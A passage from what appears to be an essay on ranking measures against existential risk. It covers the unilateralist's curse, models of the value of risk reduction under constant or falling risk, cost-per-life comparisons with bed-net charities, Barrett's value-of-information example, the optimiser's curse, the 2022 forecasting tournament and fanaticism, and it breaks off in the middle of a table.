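Another remedy is for each actor to demand stronger evidence, because its decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the initiative's value at above 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates it at above 1. With four actors, this higher threshold cuts the chance that someone launches an initiative worth −1 from 50% to about 9%. The chance that someone launches one worth +1 falls only from nearly 100% to 94%.

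The third remedy lets people keep their own opinions but asks them to follow a common rule when they act. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) summed this up as "comply in action, defy in thought" in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though it would leave everything to one person's judgment. They preferred deferring to existing laws and customs that discourage people from acting alone. They cited a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused, after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons.

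Critics think the problem is overstated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without society's consent and points out that the paper it criticizes concedes that history does not clearly support the principle it proposes. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that whether the curse affects actors depends on how they reason, since those who know they are fallible will act more cautiously.

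Measures that could cause a global catastrophe remain dangerous despite both objections. The historical record includes many unilateral acts that turned out well, but it could not include one that ended humanity, because no one would have survived to record it. Cautious actors also can't protect the world from an incautious one. If nineteen of the twenty countries use a strict threshold and the last does not, the last still has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake.

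## What a given reduction in risk is worth

Net risk reduction is enough to rank two measures only if they lower the same risk over the same period. If they act at different times or prevent different outcomes, or if the money could go to an ordinary good cause instead, a funder also needs to know what survival is worth.

Suppose two measures have the same price. One lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the other lowers by 5 percentage points the probability of a famine that would kill a tenth of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, the extinction measure saves 8 million lives in expectation and the famine measure saves 40 million. If we ignore the famine's effect on later births, the extinction measure is better only if extinction would also prevent more than 32 billion future lives, each counting as much as a present one.

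Estimates of that number fall on both sides of 32 billion. Bostrom (2013) used 10^16 lives as a conservative figure. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, contrasts this with a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule would choose the extinction measure in the example, unless the famine might lead to a permanent collapse.

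One objection to maxipok is that OK outcomes can differ greatly in value. William MacAskill, among others, has recently argued that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as ensuring survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives are worth on average 30% as much as the best possible future. Raising that average to 33% does as much good as raising the chance of survival to 88%. Defenders of maxipok can reply that improvements to values or institutions may fade, whereas extinction is certainly permanent.

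Recoverable disasters may also matter more than maxipok implies. Thorstad cites work by the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that wars and famines in the coming decades could change the number of future people a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. If such a disaster is a hundred times as likely as extinction, preventing it could be at least as valuable.

The other main objection concerns the size of the future. Bostrom calculated that if 10^16 people will live in the future, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that 10^16 people will live only if humanity lasts a billion years. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep existential risk below about two in a million in every century. Preventing a catastrophe in this century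 does not reduce the risk in later centuries.

### If the risk never falls

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a simple model of this problem, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, developed further. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. The risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

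*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% this comes to only 4*v*.

Now suppose a measure removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving the century is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for everything after it, which adds up to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r* = *f* × *v*

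The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, a measure is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter. Removing 1% of the risk is therefore worth 0.01*v* whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing all of it is worth only *v*, the value of one century.

If we count in percentage points instead, a one-point reduction is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. People who think every century is very dangerous should therefore value each point less than optimists do, though most of them assume the opposite.

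Thorstad's later paper *High risk, low reward* shows how far other assumptions can raise these values. At a constant risk of 20%, the 1% cut is worth:

- 0.05*v* if the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed
- 0.45*v* if it grows with the square of that number
- 6*v* if it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed

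If each century is worth the same, lowering the risk by 1% in every future century raises the value of the cut to only 0.05*v*.

### If the danger passes

Many people who think existential risk is high now also expect it to fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. This view is called the time of perils hypothesis.

Let *q* be the risk per century once the danger has passed. If that happens at the end of this century and *q* is 0.01%, surviving this century is worth *v* ÷ *q*, or 10,000*v*. The same 1% cut in a 20% risk is then worth

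0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000*v* = 20*v*

which is 2,000 times as much as under constant risk. The present risk no longer cancels either. If it were 2% instead of 20%, the cut would be worth 2*v*.

When a measure works matters much more if the danger ends with this century than if risk is constant. Removing 1% of next century's risk is worth 0.008*v* under either assumption. That is 80% of the value of the same cut this century if risk is constant, but 1/2,500 of it if the danger ends with this century.

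A longer period of danger lowers the gain, because humanity is less likely to reach the safe period. If the danger lasts *N* centuries, the gain is

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous period, and the rest is the value gained afterwards. The table shows the value of a 1% cut when the present risk is 20%.

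| Centuries of danger | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2*v* | 2*v* | 20*v* |
| 2 | 0.16*v* | 1.6*v* | 16*v* |
| 5 | 0.09*v* | 0.8*v* | 8.2*v* |
| 10 | 0.04*v* | 0.3*v* | 2.7*v* |
| 20 | 0.01*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.3*v* |
| 50 | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |

The danger therefore has to be short and the later risk very low for the gain to be large.

Arvo Muñoz Morán has extended the model to other paths that risk might take, and Rethink Priorities (2023) uses his work to show how much depends on the time of perils. He combines four paths (constant risk, one dangerous period, two dangerous periods, and a steady decline) with five patterns of growth in value. The results for a measure whose effect lasts a given number of years range over about eight orders of magnitude. Growth matters far more than a second dangerous period, which lowers the measure's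 value by only about a quarter on the default settings. With one dangerous period, cubic growth makes the measure about 11 million times as valuable as no growth does.

### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon. People who think present risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. So they need a reason to expect risk to fall, and in the table's last column it has to fall by a factor of 2,000.

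Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk. Greater unity, for example, would give governments more reason to reduce risks that threaten everyone. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so unification would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. For the United States the factor would be about 24, still far below 2,000.

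Growth could also make humanity safer. In Aschenbrenner's model, societies eventually become rich enough to push the risk towards zero by spending on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he points out that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas engineered pathogens and misaligned AI come from technology. Technology also improves safety, but safety technology can itself be dangerous. The result also depends on societies spending the best possible amount on safety, while real governments have an incentive to leave the cost to others.

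Space settlement would protect against natural disasters, but Ord put the existential risk from these at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A pathogen or a hostile AI could probably reach a nearby colony. Settlements around distant stars would be safer because a threat would take years to reach them, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

A footnote in *High risk, low reward* sets aside what may be the strongest argument against the paper's position, that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage every other risk. This could happen within decades, which would satisfy the condition that the period of danger be short. Turchin thought this kind of measure was the most dangerous in itself.

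The hypothesis can matter even to a funder who thinks it unlikely. If there is a 5% chance that the danger ends this century and later risk is 0.01%, the 1% cut is worth about 1*v*, a hundred times its value under constant risk. Even a 1 in 2,000 chance would double the constant-risk value. So showing that the hypothesis is probably false is not enough to establish that reducing existential risk has only modest value, unless one also objects to basing decisions on small chances of vast payoffs.

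The dispute has a large effect on published estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a future of a million years and found that cutting a 2% risk from engineered pandemics by 1% would cost $0.125 per life-year. Thorstad assumed a total existential risk of 20% in every century and found that the cost rises to $50 per life-year if the programme lowers pandemic risk in all future centuries, and to $250 if it does so only in this one. Good global health charities can save a life-year for about $100. But if total risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, humanity can expect to last another million years, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, and the cost returns to $0.125.

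### Counting people alive now or soon

A funder can avoid this dispute by leaving out the distant future. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that American officials place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year.

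The figure of 5% of GDP a year depends on how much of the risk the spending removes. Removing only a fifth of the risk would be worth 1% of GDP a year. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify spending about 13% of one year's GDP, or 0.7% a year for two decades. That is still a large sum, but only about a seventh of the 5% a year implied by the official value of a life.

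Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case to governments in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts a country's own citizens, already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without any special concern for the distant future. For instance, if each life is valued at $10 million, lowering the chance of dying by 0.01 percentage points for each of 340 million Americans is worth $340 billion.

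Charities are a tougher benchmark because they can save lives cheaply. Rethink Priorities compared twelve hypothetical $100 million projects with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Rethink Priorities counted everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that population and quality of life stay close to today's. Bed nets add about 19 healthy years of life per $1,000 spent.

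A project that lowers existential risk by about 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion does roughly ten times as much good as the nets. One that lowers it by 0.002 points per $1 billion does slightly less good than the nets. These are expected reductions, which account for the chance that a project fails or backfires. For example, two projects differ only in how likely their effect is to be good if they have one. The project with a 90% chance has an expected reduction of 0.016 points, twice the 0.008 points of the project with a 55% chance.

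### The risk a planner would accept for growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar catastrophe.) In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if humans keep control. If AI takes over all important decisions and shares human goals, consumption grows by 30% a year in the main example. If AI takes over and is misaligned, everyone dies at once.

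The planner discounts the future at 3% a year in this example, which puts 95% of the weight on the first century. The answer then depends mainly on θ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With consumption *C*, the value of a year is

(*C*^(1 − θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

When θ is above 1, this value cannot exceed 1 ÷ (θ − 1), however rich people become. When θ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, except in the last column, which shows the earliest acceptable date of extinction in a different gamble, where extinction is certain but comes later.

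| θ | Acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(The paper's text gives the third risk as 0.0028%, but its formula and table of results give 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

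Their very low figures also depend on how good life is today. The formula gives a year no value when *C* is 1, which they describe as the minimum for subsistence. The published results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 1.5, life today is then already worth more than 99% of the maximum, so growth can add almost nothing. If people today consumed 50 times the minimum, the acceptable risk would be about 9% with θ at 1.5 and 1% with θ at 2. A planner should still be cautious, but much less so than the published figures imply.

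This model also includes only benefits from consumption. In Bostrom's 2026 calculation, a risk of up to 97% was acceptable because he assumed that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. The acceptable risk therefore depends at least as much on whether AI would cure ageing as on how fast it would make the economy grow.

### Which measures need the future

The next table applies these ways of counting to several measures described earlier. The "cost per life" column counts only the 8 billion people a catastrophe would kill. The other two columns also count later generations, at 10 billion people per century. For comparison, a good global health charity saves a life for about $5,000, or a life-year for about $100.

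| Measure | Cost per life | Cost per life-year, 20% risk in every century | Cost per life-year, risk falls to 0.01% after this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research, at 0.17 points per $1 billion | $74 | $0.12 | under 1 cent |
| International authority (invented) | $810 | $1.30 | under 1 cent |
| Better health systems, if engineered pandemics pose a 2% risk | $156,000 | $250 | $0.125 |
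| Defence against extinction-level asteroids | $5 million | $8,000 | $4 |
| Better health systems, with risk based on past attacks and wars | $22–62 million | $36,000–100,000 | $18–50 |
| Refuge for 1,000 people (invented) | over $1 billion | $0.30 | under 1 cent |

AI safety research is a better use of money than bed nets even if we ignore future generations. This is based on a guess that doubling the field would cut AI risk by 3%. If the reduction were only 0.1%, the low end of the published range, saving a life would cost about $2,200, still less than with bed nets.

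Asteroid defence and the health programme based on past attacks match the charity only if humanity has a very long future. Both reduce risks so small that saving an expected four or five more centuries does not justify the cost. The other health programme also falls short of the charity unless the danger passes, but its cost estimate does not count the lives that better health systems would save in ordinary outbreaks.

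Governments can justify more risk reduction than charities because they will pay much more to save a life. At $10 million per life, the health programme against a 2% risk is worth funding, and so is asteroid defence if the government counts every life in the world. If the American government counted only its own citizens, each measure would cost it about 24 times as much per life. The health programme would still be worth funding, at $3.7 million per life, but asteroid defence would not, at about $118 million.

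The refuge is a special case because almost everyone alive today would die even if it worked. It saves about four of its occupants in expectation for $5 billion, so no government could justify it by counting present lives. But it can be cost-effective even without a vast future, since it saves a life-year for about 30 cents if the survivors rebuild within a century and humanity then lasts only four more centuries on average. Its value depends on whether people not yet born count at all, and on whether the survivors could rebuild.

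The "cost per life" column also counts some people not yet born, since a catastrophe late in the century would mostly kill people born after today. This matters most for the international authority, which would start work after about 57 years if the hazard is constant. If only a sixth of today's population were still alive, on average, when the authority averted a catastrophe, it would cost about $4,900 for each person alive today whom it saved, which is hardly better than bed nets.

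## Ranking measures when the estimates are very uncertain

A cost of $74 or $5 million per life looks precise, but each figure is a product of several inputs, and some of those inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A funder can still rank two measures if the gap between them is larger than the likely errors. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, tested this on a small example by giving each input a range of possible values instead of a single figure. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.)

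### Asteroid tracking or a year's food

One of Barrett's two measures is a system for tracking asteroids and pushing them off course. At $250 million a year for 30 years, it costs $7.5 billion. The other is a stockpile that could feed all 7 billion people then alive for a year. At 70 cents per person per day, roughly what the world's poorest people spend on food, it costs about $1,800 billion.

He considered three dangers: asteroids bright enough for telescopes to find, dark comets that telescopes may miss until it is too late, and nuclear war. Tracking helps only against bright asteroids, while food could help people survive any of the three.

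Barrett used uniform and triangular distributions. In a uniform distribution, every value between two limits is equally likely. A triangular distribution peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero on each side. Its mean is the average of the lowest, most likely and highest values.

| Input | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk from bright asteroids | 15% (the share not yet found) × 1 in 300,000 × a triangular factor (0.5, 1, 2) | 5.8 × 10^−7 |
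| Annual risk from dark comets | 1 in 300,000 × a uniform factor (0 to 4) × a triangular factor (0.5, 1, 2) | 7.8 × 10^−6 |
| Annual risk from nuclear war | Triangular (0, 0.0001, 0.001) | 3.7 × 10^−4 |
| Share of a danger that a measure removes | Uniform (10% to 90%) | 50% |

Multiplying the means and dividing by the cost gives the reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar:

- tracking: 0.5 × 5.8 × 10^−7 ÷ 7.5 billion = 4 × 10^−17
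- food, without nuclear war: 0.5 × 8.4 × 10^−6 ÷ 1,800 billion = 2 × 10^−18
- food, with nuclear war: 0.5 × 3.75 × 10^−4 ÷ 1,800 billion = 1 × 10^−16

Tracking is therefore about 17 times as cost-effective as food if the analysis leaves out nuclear war, but food is almost three times as cost-effective as tracking if the analysis includes it. Barrett also drew 10,000 random sets of inputs from the ranges. Tracking had a 99.9% chance of being the better measure when nuclear war was left out, and food had an 80% chance when it was included.

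The scope of the analysis often depends on who commissions it. A space agency is responsible for asteroids but not for nuclear war, so it would have little reason to consider measures related to food.

Even with nuclear war included, the result depends on the upper part of the range for its annual risk. Food is the better measure if that risk is above about 0.013%. Barrett's most likely value is 0.01%, so an analyst who used that figure would choose tracking. The range extends up to 0.1%, which raises the mean to 0.037%, above that threshold.

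Barrett described the model as purely illustrative. The nuclear range is loosely based on published estimates, and the 10–90% range for effectiveness is an assumption. He also counted the stockpile's full purchase price as its cost, although people could eat the food before it expired and recover most of the money. If the net cost were about $110 billion, the food stockpile would match tracking even without nuclear war.

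### Finding out before choosing

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if someone reduces an uncertainty before making it. Information is valuable only if it could change the decision.

Suppose the invented international authority has a 90% chance of carrying a 1% side risk and a 10% chance of carrying a 30% side risk. After allowing for the 50% chance that governments never set it up, supporting it lowers the total risk by 1.18 percentage points if the side risk is 1% and raises it by 10.9 points if the side risk is 30%. On average, supporting it slightly raises the risk, so a funder who has to decide now should refuse. If research could show which side risk is the true one, the funder would support the authority only if it were 1%, for an expected reduction of 0.9 × 1.18, or about 1.1 points. The information is therefore worth more than twice as much as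 the invented refuge, which lowers the risk by 0.43 points.

Research is rarely that conclusive. A study that detected only half of the dangerous authorities, but never misclassified a safe one as dangerous, would still be worth about 0.5 points.

Barrett measured the value of information in dollars, as the most a funder could spend on research before buying the better measure and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as by choosing immediately. This value is zero if the funder would have chosen the better measure without the research. If the other measure is *r* times as cost-effective and costs *C*, the value is *C* × (*r* − 1).

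If the analysis includes nuclear war, perfect information is worth $2 billion on average across all the draws. Tracking is more cost-effective than food in 20% of the draws, and the $2 billion implies that in those draws it is about 2.3 times as cost-effective on average.

Without nuclear war, perfect information is worth $400 million, but this figure is less meaningful. It comes from about ten of the 10,000 draws, in which food turns out to be slightly better and the funder switches to a $1,800 billion stockpile. A funder who doesn't have that much can't switch, so the information is worth almost nothing to them.

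Both figures are upper limits, because real research leaves some uncertainty. Barrett recommended starting with a rough model of as many risks and measures as possible, then researching whichever inputs have the highest value of information.

### Funding the best measure first

Once the measures are ranked, Barrett's procedure is to fund the most cost-effective one, then the next, until the money runs out or the risk is low enough. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) compares the choice to packing a knapsack, where one large item may leave no room for several smaller ones.

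Funding measures in order of cost-effectiveness works well if each measure is small compared with the budget, or if the funder can buy part of it. Otherwise it can lead to a much worse choice. Suppose a government has exactly $1,800 billion and leaves nuclear war out of the analysis. The ranking puts tracking first, and buying it leaves too little for the whole food stockpile. If a partial stockpile were useless, the government would do better to buy only the stockpile, which lowers the risk 14 times as much as tracking. In practice, a slightly smaller stockpile would still be useful, and the money left after tracking would pay for 99.6% of the full one.

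The funder also has to recalculate after each purchase, because the first measure changes how much the second can add. For example, tracking halves the risk from bright asteroids that food could remove. This hardly matters here, but it would matter a lot for two refuges that protect against the same disasters.

Some rankings need less precise inputs than others. Baum and Barrett point out that when one measure reduces several risks, their relative sizes matter less. A stockpile that works equally well after a nuclear war and a volcanic eruption has the same value however the total risk is divided between them. A measure that lowers one risk and raises another is much harder to judge, because an error in either estimate can change the result from good to bad.

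### How errors multiply

Suppose a measure's benefit is the product of four factors, and each factor's true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between a tenth of the best guess and ten times it. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. The best guess is then the median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it.

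SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), warn that multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high values, overstates the uncertainty, because several extreme values rarely occur together. With the four estimates here, that method suggests the product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the equivalent range is a factor of 100. (Denkenberger and colleagues' two models for a loss of industry differ by a factor of about 300.) But if one optimistic person supplied all four guesses, the errors may all be in the same direction, and the wider range is more realistic.

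The mean is much further from the median than these ranges suggest. If the true value is a tenth of the best guess, the estimate is too high by 0.9 times the guess, but if it is ten times the best guess, the estimate is too low by 9 times the guess. For a single factor, this makes the mean

e^((ln 10)² ÷ 2) = 14.2

times the median. For the product of four factors, the mean is 14.2^4, or about 40,000 times the median. An analyst who multiplies four best guesses therefore gets a reasonable middle estimate of the benefit but underestimates its expected value by a factor of 40,000.

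Half of that expected value comes from cases with a total probability of about 1 in 500,000. A simulation with 10,000 draws, like Barrett's, would probably include none of them. His ranges have fixed upper limits, so his model does not have this problem.

Probabilities also cannot be higher than 1. The table shows the effect of this limit if all four factors are probabilities and any value above 1 counts as 1.

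| Best guess for each factor | Mean of the product ÷ its median |
|---|---|
| 10% | 76 |
| 1% | 3,500 |
| 0.1% | 21,000 |
| No upper limit | 40,000 |

The limit makes a large difference when the probabilities are fairly high but little difference when they are tiny. It doesn't affect inputs that aren't probabilities, such as the number of people who will ever live.

A few extreme cases can therefore still decide a ranking, as with the treaty that ranked above a food reserve because of a 5% chance of success. The rarer the success, the harder its probability is to estimate. An institution might have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 10 percentage points and otherwise do almost nothing. Its value would halve if that chance were really 0.5%, and no expert can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

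An error shared by the estimates for two measures does not affect their ranking. If a vaccine programme and an air-filtration programme both protect against engineered pandemics, a mistake about how likely such pandemics are changes both estimates by the same factor. Rankings are therefore usually most reliable among measures against the same danger.

### The optimiser's curse

The measure with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are correct on average. A measure may rank first because it is good, because its estimate happens to be too high, or both. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the shortfall can be substantial.

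If ten measures are equally good and their estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, where a standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. With 100 measures, roughly the number Turchin collected, it is too high by 2.5 standard errors. If a typical error is a factor of ten, the best-looking of ten measures is typically about 35 times worse than its estimate.

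The optimizer's curse is weaker when the measures' true values differ. The table gives Smith and Winkler's results for three measures with evenly spaced true values. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original figures after a consultant found an error in their simulation that had made the problem look smaller than it was.

| Gap between true values, in standard errors | Average disappointment, as first published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best measure |
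|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected from a measure of that kind before estimating it. If both the errors and the true values follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

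prior + *w* × (estimate − prior), where *w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *σ* is the standard error, and *τ* is how much the true values of comparable measures vary. The rougher the estimate, the smaller *w* is and the closer the result is to the prior.

For example, suppose a funder expects a typical measure to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. The estimated reduction is 0.77 points for the invented authority, with a standard error of 1 point, and 0.43 points for the refuge, with a standard error of 0.2 points. The table gives the adjusted estimates.

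| Variation among true values (*τ*) | Authority | Refuge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 point | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The refuge ranks first if measures mostly have similar effects, because the authority's rough estimate of 0.77 is then probably too high. If some measures are much better than others, the authority may well be one of them and stays ahead. If both measures had the same prior and equally rough estimates, the adjustment would make the winner look less impressive but would never change the order.

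Karnofsky applied this correction to charity in 2011, when he was at GiveWell. He argued that donors should not take very large but rough estimates of a charity's benefits literally. If the prior is 0, *τ* is 1, and the standard error always equals the estimate, the correction reduces an estimate of 1 to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to 0.01, so raising the estimate above 1 makes the measure look worse.

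This result depends on the shape of the prior. Under a bell curve with a *τ* of 1, a true value of 10 is practically impossible, so almost any other explanation for the estimate is more likely. Suppose instead that the true values vary by factors, and that both the variation and the error are a factor of ten. A measure that seems 100 times as good as a typical one is then adjusted to 10 times as good, and one that seems 10,000 times as good is adjusted to 100 times, so the measure with the larger estimate still ranks higher.

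We have little basis for choosing between these priors for existential risk reduction, because nobody has a record of how much past measures lowered the risk. One alternative is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from all the estimates being compared. According to a 2026 blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later used this method. The method works less well if one person guessed all the values, because the variation between them then reflects that person's habits as well as real differences between the measures.

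### How good the estimates are

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

The review informally rated ten methods, and this table shows six of them. "Ease of use" means how easily a small research group could apply the method, and "usefulness" covers both policy and communication.

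| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
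| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

(A Bayesian network is a diagram of how each event changes the probability of others. Unlike a basic fault tree, it can represent a crisis that makes several safeguards fail together.)

The most rigorous methods are the hardest to use, which may explain why weaker ones are so common. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured questioning, especially the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers.

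Estimates made with the same method can differ widely. Two groups estimated the risk that experiments on influenza viruses would start a global pandemic. Both multiplied the probability that a laboratory worker is infected by the probability that the infection escapes, but their results differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

Historical records are also incomplete. They cannot include an event that ended humanity, and by chance they may lack rare events that people could survive. An event with a 0.4% annual probability has a 67% chance of not happening in a given century. Near misses, such as asteroids that pass close to Earth, provide some evidence about how likely such events are.

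Beard and colleagues also found that researchers continue to cite weak estimates when better ones exist, and often leave out how uncertain an estimate is. They suspect this is partly to protect reputations, since admitting uncertainty can make a researcher seem less credible. They point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a better example, because it reports how likely something is separately from how confident it is in that judgement. Funders could ask for both when they commission an estimate.

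### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts Clancy used, ran from June to October 2022 and tested whether debate could bring estimates closer together. The organisers rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Debate did little to narrow the gap.

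An eightfold disagreement matters for only some decisions. The earlier estimate that AI safety research saves a life for $74 was based on an AI risk of a little over 5%. The cost rises to about $130 at the experts' 3% and about $1,000 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both are well below the $5,000 that a good global health charity needs to save a life, so a donor choosing between AI safety research and such a charity doesn't have to know which group is right.

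This holds only if the other inputs are roughly correct. If doubling the safety field would cut AI risk by only 0.1% instead of 3%, saving a life would cost about $30,000 at the superforecasters' figure, and the charity would be better. Neither the superforecasters' figure nor the smaller risk reduction would reverse the ranking on its own.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which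 favours such rules.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

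The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

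The AI results are some reason to trust the experts more on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. They are a much weaker reason to trust the experts on whether such AI would cause extinction, which depends on how it behaves and how people respond. The four tests also measured related abilities, so a single surprise about the speed of AI progress could explain all four errors.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But the most accurate participants were no more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate. A funder therefore can't use short-term accuracy to choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

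The scores support combining forecasts. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is a large improvement. However, it did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters thought this 1% likely, and experts 9%.

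## Decision rules for when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A funder who cannot choose between the tournament's two estimates of extinction risk from AI could average them and still maximise expected utility. But some philosophers doubt that maximising expected utility is the right rule even when the probabilities are exact, and others doubt that anyone can supply usable probabilities for such questions.

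### Tiny chances of enormous value

If value has no upper limit, a large enough prize can make up for any nonzero probability, however small. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a self-proclaimed wizard offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10^17 chance that the offer is genuine, his expected gain is ten happy days, which is probably worth more than his wallet. If he thinks the chance is lower, the wizard can offset this by promising more days.

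In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses "fanaticism" for the view that, for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good would be better. An obvious way to avoid fanaticism is to treat probabilities below some very small limit as zero. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon set the limit at 1 in 10,000, and the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion in 2019. The table applies both limits to earlier examples.

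| Action | Chance that it prevents a catastrophe | Counts under Buffon's limit | Counts under Monton's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
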